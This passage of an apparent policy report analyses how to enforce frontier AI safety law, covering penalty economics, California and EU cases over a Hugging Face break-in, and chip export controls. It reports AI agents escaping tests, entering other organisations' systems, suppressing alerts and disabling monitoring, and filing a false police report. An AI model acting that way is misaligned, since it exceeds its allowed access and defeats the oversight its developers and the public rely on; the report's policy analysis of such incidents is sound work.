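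Other pressures sometimes mattered more than the fine. When the board had a policy of putting cost first, five models complied at most 4% of the time, whatever the penalty. When the rule was neutrally worded and the fine was small, an employee pleading an urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9% or less. News that a regulator had fined another company raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. Publicising a few successful cases might therefore be a cheap way to influence such agents, if the news reaches them.

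The simulation was about toner, and nobody tested whether the models would make the same choice about an AI safety rule. The fine was also only a sentence in a prompt, and companies write their agents' prompts. Okamoto and colleagues advise companies to leave out penalty amounts when they use models like Gemini. A company that wanted to break the rule could instead tell its agent that fines are small or that cost comes first, then deny having ordered a violation. The law can prevent this by holding the company responsible for its agents' decisions, whether or not a manager approved them. Investigators would often have evidence, because the models mentioned the rule in 96% of the roughly 6,700 violations the researchers classified.

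### Taking away the profit

Because the gain varies so much between companies, a legislature can tie the penalty to it. New York does this for corporate crimes, where the maximum fine can be three times the financial gain, according to the New York State Senate's *Myrie Bill Increasing Corporate Penalties Signed Into Law* (2025). To deter a company, the expected fine must exceed the gain, so a fine of three times the gain works only if the chance of paying it is above one third. If the chance is 10%, the fine must be more than ten times the gain. Violations of the RAISE Act are civil matters, so New York's rule for crimes does not cover them.

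Disgorgement, a court order to give up the profits of unlawful conduct, removes the gain and nothing more. A company that keeps its profit nine times out of ten and returns it once still comes out ahead. To deter it, a court would have to add a fine f such that

p × (g + f) > g

or f > g × (1 − p)/p. At p = 10%, that is nine times the gain, or about $3.9 billion on top of the $430 million.

The court would also have to work out how much of a developer's profit came from skipping a test, and the $430 million figure depends on two guesses that a defendant's economists would dispute. American law also limits disgorgement. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could obtain no more than a wrongdoer's net profits, and that the money should generally go to the victims, but there are no victims if skipping the test harmed no one.

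An authority can sometimes take away a company's product instead of imposing a fine. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. New York's new law on chatbots that act as companions to children also allows penalties such as shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, according to the Associated Press report *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Boston 25 News). Deleting a frontier model would destroy a very expensive asset, but the developer would keep what it had learned and perhaps a successor trained with the model's help.

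Daily penalties suit a violation that continues after the regulator has found it. The company can then be almost certain of paying for every further day, so the daily penalty only has to exceed the daily gain. For a gain of $430 million a month, it would have to exceed about $14 million a day, fourteen times what RAISE Act 2.0 would allow for a first violation. The bill's limit of $1 million a day would have been less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue by May 2026, although Biometric Update judges that it would hurt even the largest companies in the sector.

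Daily penalties are weaker before anyone discovers the violation. At $1 million a day, the penalty for an undetected violation would take almost twelve years to reach $4.3 billion.

### Stopping the model

An order to withdraw a model, or to suspend its development, affects current revenue instead of last year's. It also does not require the regulator to work out the gain. Suppose that a developer saves d months by skipping a test, and that every month of delay is worth the same amount to it. If it faces a suspension of L months with probability p, skipping the test does not pay when

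p × L > d

If breaking the rule saves one month and p = 10%, the suspension has to last more than ten months, whether a month is worth $50 million or $3 billion. A shorter suspension might be enough in practice, because taking a product away from customers usually costs more than releasing it late.

The European Commission can already restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan reports. American proposals would create similar powers:

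- The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way of shutting their systems down, as WLRN also explains. A stop order is of little use if the developer has no such method.
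- RAISE Act 2.0 could limit a developer's computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).
- In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a federal power to block the release of unsafe models, which companies could challenge in court, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

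Court review protects companies from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it takes time, and a judge may suspend the order in the meantime. The high standard in the Frontier Act also limits use of the power. A missed test or a false statement would rarely prove that a catastrophe is imminent, so the power could stop a dangerous project but do little to deter routine violations.

A stop order also harms people who did nothing wrong. By the time a regulator acts, hospitals, software companies and government departments may depend on the model, and ministers may worry about handing the lead to a foreign rival. Developers know this, and if they doubt that a regulator would ever withdraw a popular model, the threat does little to deter them. A shorter or narrower order that the regulator would actually use may deter them more. A ban on new customers, for example, would stop a company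 from profiting from its early release while existing users looked for a replacement. No order can recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

### Developers that cannot pay

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the limits of damages in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). A judgment-proof company, one that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes, takes too little care and has too much incentive to take up the dangerous activity.

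In the example from the beginning of the report, skipping a safety test gains a developer $50 million and creates a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage to outsiders. If the law makes the developer liable for all of that damage and it can pay the full amount, it expects to lose $100 million by skipping the test, so it runs the test. If it can pay only $2 billion, it expects to lose $20 million by skipping the test, so it skips it. Liability makes the test worthwhile only if the developer can pay more than $5 billion.

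Even the largest frontier developers, which investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars, may be unable to pay the claims after an accident, because much of that value is expected future profit that the accident could wipe out. A company can also place its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Legislators can require a minimum amount of capital, make parent companies liable for their subsidiaries, or require insurance, which a later section discusses.

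Shavell's problem limits fines as well. If a company can raise only $2 billion, a $4.3 billion fine is in effect a $2 billion fine. To deter a violation worth $430 million, the regulator would then have to raise p above 21.5%. If the violation were worth more than $2 billion, no fine would deter it even if the company were certain to be caught, so the regulator would need an order that stops the conduct.

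Gabriel Weil, a law professor, tries to make liability work despite this problem in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). He argues that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The developer would then be strictly liable, meaning it would have to pay for the harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a victim has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, which is hard when nobody knows how to make the system safe. Courts also seldom ask whether the developer should have built the system at all.

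Strict liability alone cannot make a developer account for a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, an award on top of compensation, in smaller cases where the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $100 million and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. If the developer only has to compensate victims of the accident, it expects to pay $1 million. If a court would also award $10 billion in punitive damages for the accident, the developer expects to pay another $100 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

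The idea is attractive because it penalises a developer for the risk before a catastrophe that could leave no court to impose a penalty. It also lets the developer decide which precautions work best, which suits a field where regulators often know less than the companies. But the example needs punitive damages of 100 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few awards with a ratio of ten to one or more would be constitutional. With a ratio of nine, the developer would expect to pay $9 million for a risk valued at $100 million. American courts also normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a condition that Weil would remove.

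An award of $10 billion could also be more than the developer can pay, which brings back the problem that Weil set out to solve. A court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts may disagree about that probability by a factor of a thousand. Some dangers may also not cause a smaller accident first. A model that behaves well until it can escape human control would give no one a reason to sue before then.

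Neither state's frontier law moves towards Weil's proposal. New York's act gives victims no right to sue over a violation, so they have to rely on general law. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

### Making managers answer personally

Executives decide whether to skip a test, but shareholders pay most of a corporate fine, and the executives may have moved to another company by the time it arrives. Personal penalties address this directly. RAISE Act 2.0 would take a step toward them by requiring a senior officer to certify the company's filings, according to PYMNTS. In corporate accounting, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, already allows up to 20 years in prison for an executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report.

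An executive who owns 1% of a company gains about $4.3 million if a shortcut earns it $430 million. If the chance of being fined is 10%, a personal fine would have to exceed $43 million to outweigh that gain, and the company or its insurer might reimburse the executive. Nobody else can serve the executive's prison sentence, so even a small chance of prison may deter more than a fine.

Prosecutors need to prove what a particular person knew, and a careful executive can avoid asking. Responsibility may then fall on people lower down. A US court sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, to seven years in prison in 2017 for his part in the emissions fraud. US prosecutors charged the company's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but he never stood trial in the United States. Requiring an officer to certify the company's safety report helps because the officer who signs cannot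 easily claim to have had nothing to do with it. The officer may also insist on better internal checks. Criminal penalties for honest mistakes in a science this unsettled would mainly drive cautious people out of safety jobs, so legislators should reserve them for deliberate lies and for disobeying an order.

### When harsher penalties backfire

If every violation carried a multibillion-dollar fine, a developer that had already committed a minor violation would have little reason to avoid a serious one. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence, an idea George Stigler developed in "The Optimum Enforcement of Laws" (1970). Suppose a regulator asks for the results of a test that a developer cut short. If cutting the test short and falsifying the results carry the same maximum penalty, and the court treats them as one violation, falsifying adds no further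 penalty and may hide the original offence. Deception therefore needs an additional penalty, large enough to outweigh the chance of escaping the first.

The AI Act has this weakness to some extent, because the same 3% maximum applies to breaking a safety duty and to withholding the information that would reveal the breach. A company that expects the full fine if it cooperates may prefer to refuse the request and contest it for as long as possible.

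Higher fines also make concealment more valuable. Suppose a company can cut its chance of paying a fine from 10% to 5% by spending $100 million on lawyers and restricting what employees write down. This reduces the expected penalty by $50 million if the fine is $1 billion and by $250 million if it is $5 billion, so the spending is worthwhile only at the higher fine. Raising the fine can therefore lower the chance that the company pays it, and the expected penalty then rises by less than the regulator intended.

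Large fines do the most damage by discouraging self-reporting, and the Hugging Face incident showed how much enforcers depend on a developer's own records. If the fine for skipping a test is $5 billion, a developer that finds it skipped one would pay the full amount if it reported the violation. If it kept quiet and had a 10% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be only $500 million, so it keeps quiet. A daily penalty strengthens this incentive because the fine for reporting grows each day the company delays.

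"Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior" (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) proposes that a company that reports its own violation should pay slightly less than it would expect to pay if it stayed silent, say $490 million in this example. Reporting is then cheaper for the company, and it saves the regulator the cost of an investigation. The company still loses money by skipping the test, because the $490 million penalty exceeds the $430 million gain.

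The discount has to end once an investigation begins or a whistleblower comes forward. Otherwise, companies would wait to report until they were about to be caught. The regulator also has to know p fairly well. If the true chance of a penalty is 5%, the expected penalty for staying silent is only $250 million, and few companies would volunteer to pay $490 million.

Even a well-chosen discount does not help if the company never looks for violations. Jennifer Arlen argued in "The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability" (1994) that strict corporate liability can discourage internal monitoring, because a company that finds evidence of its employees' offences also creates evidence against itself. For the same reason, a frontier developer could decide not to keep detailed logs of what its agents do during training. To prevent that, the law has to make monitoring a separate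 duty with its own penalty. A regulator can check that logs exist much more easily than it can find out what the developer chose not to record.

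## Bringing a case against an AI developer

A penalty deters a company only if an enforcer can turn a suspicion into a case and win it. In California, the attorney general investigates and then has to persuade a judge. In the European Union, the Commission both investigates and decides, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

| Stage | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | News, incident reports, whistleblowers, watchdogs | The same, plus complaints from companies that build on a model |
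| Demand for information | Investigative subpoena | Request for information |
| Closer examination | Disclosure of documents and sworn testimony, once the state has sued | The AI Office's own evaluation of the model |
| Formal accusation | Complaint to a court | Formal proceedings, then preliminary findings |
| Decision | A judge, unless the parties settle | The Commission |
| Appeal | State appeal courts | EU courts in Luxembourg |
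| Reached by early December 2026 | Complaint against OpenAI | Replies from OpenAI and Anthropic under review |

### A watchdog's allegation under SB 53

Anyone can report a suspected breach of SB 53, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a detailed public accusation in September 2026.

OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. According to Forlini, it commits the company to assessing each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model gets a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Its published safety reports gave no tiers for any of these models, and the Midas Project alleges at least three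 violations.

OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53. It describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its risk management, and says the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. It assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so this defence covers at most three of the four risks.

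If OpenAI assigned the tiers without publishing them, it may have kept the promise in its framework, though SB 53 separately requires a summary of the risk assessments with each release. If it never assigned them, its position is much weaker. An outsider cannot tell which is true, but the attorney general could find out with a subpoena.

The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted each of the twelve missing tiers. Either amount is probably enough if OpenAI merely neglected paperwork, but far too little if an honestly assigned tier would have required a safeguard that delayed Astra. No enforcement action on the allegation had become public by early December.

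### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

California Attorney General Rob Bonta based his case against OpenAI on older laws. He announced a formal investigation of the break-in in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks.

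The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It alleges that the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

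Suing gives the state a stronger way to get those details, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over records and its employees to testify under oath. A lawsuit may also bring in witnesses. When it sued, Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarises the state's two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that it allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning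 it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe tests outweighs their social value.

The case does not appear to depend on SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance provision of the Civil Code, and news reports of the complaint do not mention SB 53. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because a breach of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. However, a claim that OpenAI should have reported the break-in would be difficult, because a state official had already said the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

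The older laws have no compute threshold and no narrow definition of an incident. But they give a developer less notice of what it must do, so OpenAI can argue that nobody had told it what counts as a safe test.

### What the state would have to prove

For its unfair competition claim, the state has to connect particular statements to particular failures. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's own technical report supports part of this allegation, since it records the warnings of May, June and July. The report doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew its public assurances were false, but California can win without proving intent if the statements were likely to deceive.

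The complaint also criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from its experimental models. This is a weaker point, because a test of how well a model can hack has to let it try. The stronger accusation is that OpenAI did not contain and monitor the models well enough during the test.

Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. Ten Californian cities and counties used it to sue lead paint makers, and three companies settled for $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the case began. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law does not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. That reasoning applies less to California's suit, which concerns OpenAI's own experiments rather than a product its customers misused.

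OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The fact that other companies have the same problem could help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's normal standard of care, but it doesn't make OpenAI's tests lawful.

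Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's disclosures. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites the company's October statement that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings invites a lawsuit. The state can reduce this danger by treating voluntary disclosure as grounds for a lower penalty, and by pursuing companies at least as hard when they disclose nothing.

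### How $2,500 could become billions

California asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It names two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with 100 placeholders for parties it may identify later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be

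80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Even this assumes that every incident broke the law. The figure comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state, and International Business Times UK notes that it doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The total could be far higher if a court counted each agent or each action. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which reconstructed some 17,600 of their actions, according to *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, from the German technology site Hardwareluxx. In a deception case, the court could instead count each customer who saw a misleading statement. The number of customers in the last row of this table is invented.

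| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| A loss-of-control incident | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| An action during the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| A customer who saw a misleading statement | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

California courts have accepted very large counts of violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the court accepted roughly 240,000 violations, largely by counting individual marketing materials. A judge also considers how serious and persistent the conduct was and what the defendant can afford, so OpenAI would not necessarily pay the maximum for each violation.

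Disgorgement could cost OpenAI more than penalties would, unless the number of violations is very high. Suppose unsafe testing brought a release forward by a month, and that month was worth $430 million, the earlier reduced estimate for Anthropic. Giving up that profit would cost over 1,000 times as much as the $400,000 penalty. The state would need to prove 86,000 violations by each defendant to reach the same sum through penalties.

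The state would have to show which profits came from the misconduct. OpenAI can reply that a hacking test earns nothing, and that it had not released one of the two models involved, as CBS News notes. The state might find it easier to claim the money OpenAI saved by not building a more secure testing environment, though a court might not accept a saving as a profit.

Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models. A specific order would matter more than a small penalty. An instruction to "test safely" would be hard to enforce, but a judge could check whether OpenAI had cut its test computers off from the internet, kept logs that agents cannot alter, and stopped every test after an unexplained escape. Violating an order under the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.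 OpenAI could easily pay that, so the main deterrent would be the judge's power to punish contempt of court.

The California Attorney General's press release on the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Disgorgement removes the company's incentive to impose that cost, while an order on testing is meant to prevent the cost from arising.

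### Other American cases

Four non-profit groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco in November. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, argues that the companies have no realistic plan for controlling their systems. It alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gave Philadelphia's police a false report, and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. It also quotes the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

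The groups, which include Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, are asking for court orders, not money. Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, and they can sue only if the conduct cost them money or property. That is a serious obstacle for a group that no agent has attacked. The California Supreme Court made this requirement easier to meet in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), when it accepted that diverting staff time to counter a harmful practice can count as such a loss. The developers can still argue that regulating a whole industry is the legislature's job, and California courts sometimes decline unfair competition cases for that reason.

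If the groups won, an order binding all five developers would have an advantage over Bonta's suit, because each defendant would lose less by obeying it than by obeying an order aimed only at itself. In Gan's model, a laboratory loses much less from a delay if its rivals slow down too. Developers outside the case could still race ahead, however.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June over harm to people who use ChatGPT. The case has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General asks the court to stop the practices and to hold Altman personally liable. The requested injunction would permanently bar OpenAI from collecting children's data without parental consent and from misrepresenting or hiding ChatGPT's risks, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over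 public safety?* (2026).

A court grants a permanent injunction only at the end of a case, so this request alone does not change ChatGPT before then. Florida also seeks up to $10,000 per violation and says the total could reach billions of dollars, which would require proving at least 100,000 violations for each billion. By November, at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT's effects on users, according to the Associated Press. These cases could make chatbots safer, but they do not directly test whether a state can police the training and internal testing of frontier models.

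A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. An inquiry does not mean that the FTC has accused a company of wrongdoing, and even a successful first case might cost a developer little, because the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually seeks an order, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also limited the agency's power to recover money directly through the courts.

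### The Commission's requests for information

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems, as Hardwareluxx reports. The company blamed a configuration error that had left the tests connected to the internet.

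The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. The exact date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because on Wednesday 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the requests had gone out that week. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, which is quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

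The Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It sent separate questions on copyright and training data to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

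Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". A simple request is milder than the alternative, in which the Commission demands information by formal decision. According to Euractiv, a company that does not answer can expect a second request and then a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself, require changes or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq explains. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and let it reply.

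The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves, and whether the break-ins had affected any organisation in the EU. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

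Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

### The research exemption

The companies have a plausible defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The break-ins happened during internal tests, and Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that experts therefore doubt that the act covers them.

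The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that OpenAI's test became one when its agents ended up on Hugging Face's servers, even though OpenAI did not intend to test them there. A Commission official told Euronews that the act could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. OpenAI could reply that an accident is not a test in real-world conditions. It could also argue that an attack on an American company's servers had too little effect in the EU, which may be why the Commission asked about European victims.

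The Commission can also examine how the company managed risk, in addition to the escape itself. Article 55 of the act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the models' "development" as well as their sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This reading gives the word "development" some effect, but it conflicts with the general exemption for development before release. A court would have to decide how much of the exemption still applies.

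The argument is harder to make for a model that has never left the company than for one already on the market, whose provider has continuing duties towards it. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that even unreleased models may fall under the act. According to Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), the July incident was reportable under the act, but future incidents may not be.

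The companies may also have a defence based on timing. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the break-ins. It may therefore have a stronger case if it investigates failures that continued after that date, such as inadequate safeguards in later tests.

If the companies win this argument, the act will do little about accidents before a model's release, when its developer knows least about it. The Commission could still regulate the model after release, but a developer might use its best models only for its own research and never release them.

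### Cases take longer than models last

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests how long a formal case might take. The Commission has opened more than a dozen proceedings under it since 2023 and fined three firms. It opened the first, against the social network X, on 18 December 2023, and fined the company €120 million almost two years later, on 5 December 2025. The decision covered misleading "verified" badges, poor records of advertising and obstacles to researchers, but questions about illegal content remained open. In January 2026 the Commission opened another case against X over sexualised images made with its AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

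If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in December 2026 and took as long as it did with X, it would decide in late 2028. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between June and September 2026. At one release every two months, OpenAI would release about a dozen more models before the decision. California's courts may be no faster. The state sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the appeals court ruled in 2022.

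An order to fix a particular model could therefore arrive when hardly anyone still uses it. Enforcers can avoid this by bringing cases about practices that continue from one model to the next, such as how a company isolates its tests and responds to alarms. California's complaint is about such practices, as were the questions the Commission sent in August.

Delay also makes a fine cheaper for the company, which can invest the money in the meantime. If it earns a return r each year and pays after t years, breaking the rule does not pay when

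p × F / (1 + r)^t > g

For a gain of $430 million and p = 10%, an immediate fine has to exceed $4.3 billion. If the company pays two years later and earns 10% a year in the meantime, the fine has to exceed $5.2 billion, or $9.7 billion if the company can earn 50% a year by buying more computing power. A legislature could offset some of the benefit of paying later by adding interest from the date of the violation.

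An enforcer can also ask for temporary measures while the case continues. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court made these easier for public authorities to get. If an authority shows that it will probably prove a violation of a law that provides for injunctions, the court presumes that stopping the conduct does more good than harm, unless the company shows that it would suffer serious damage.

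The Commission's draft procedural rules for the AI Act would also let it take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before finishing an investigation (Digital Watch, *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*). It would need to show an apparent violation and a risk of serious damage.

TikTok's case suggests that the threat of suspension alone can work. In April 2024, the European Commission opened a case over an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August, 105 days after the case began, it made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU permanently. A frontier developer would probably fight harder against withdrawing its main model, because it would give up much more. But it might accept a narrower measure, such as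 halting hacking tests until an outside engineer has checked that the agents cannot get out of the test environment.

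## Limiting access to AI chips and computing power

Fines and court orders have little effect on an AI developer in a country that will not cooperate. But the developer still needs chips, and a government that controls the supply can withhold them.

### Why chips are a point of control

Very few companies can make chips good enough to train a frontier model. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. American export law applies to all of these firms to some degree, because it also covers certain foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that wants tighter controls, claims that China gets over 90% of its AI computing power from Western suppliers. It says Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, makes 200,000 AI chips a year, compared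 with an estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for a single Nvidia model. Huawei may have increased production since then.

Training also takes many chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, needs about 32,000 chips. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) mentions an order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. If each server held the usual eight chips, the price was about $35,000 per chip, and 32,000 chips would cost about $1.1 billion.

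With servers and cooling, 32,000 chips would draw around 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes. The local electricity company will notice a customer of that size, and the building and its cooling equipment are visible from a satellite.

Governments have got much further with some controls than with others. By early December 2026 they stood as follows:

| Measure | In force | Proposed | Only a design |
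|---|---|---|---|
| Sale and export licences | US controls since 2022 | A ban on selling newer chips to China; limits on chipmaking machines | Certified distributors and approved shippers |
| Registers of large clusters | Monthly reports on some US exports | A Malaysian disclosure duty | A complete register |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | US rule of November 2026 | A law to put that rule on firmer ground | Checks on how safely a customer trains its model |
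| Chips that report their location | Nvidia software at some sites | A legal duty to track exported chips | Tracking that does not rely on the owner's cooperation |
| Chips that need a renewable licence | None | None | Several published designs |

### Export licences

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, which can refuse it or attach conditions.

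US policy on selling AI chips to China has changed direction several times. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the export rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restrictions in July, after which China limited imports of the chip. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to sell a stronger chip, the H200, to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

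The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to users in the United States. This limit is generous, because if Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could have applied to send half a million to China, enough for about fifteen simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations.

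In practice, Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress may soon reduce the government's freedom to allow such sales. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips. None was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

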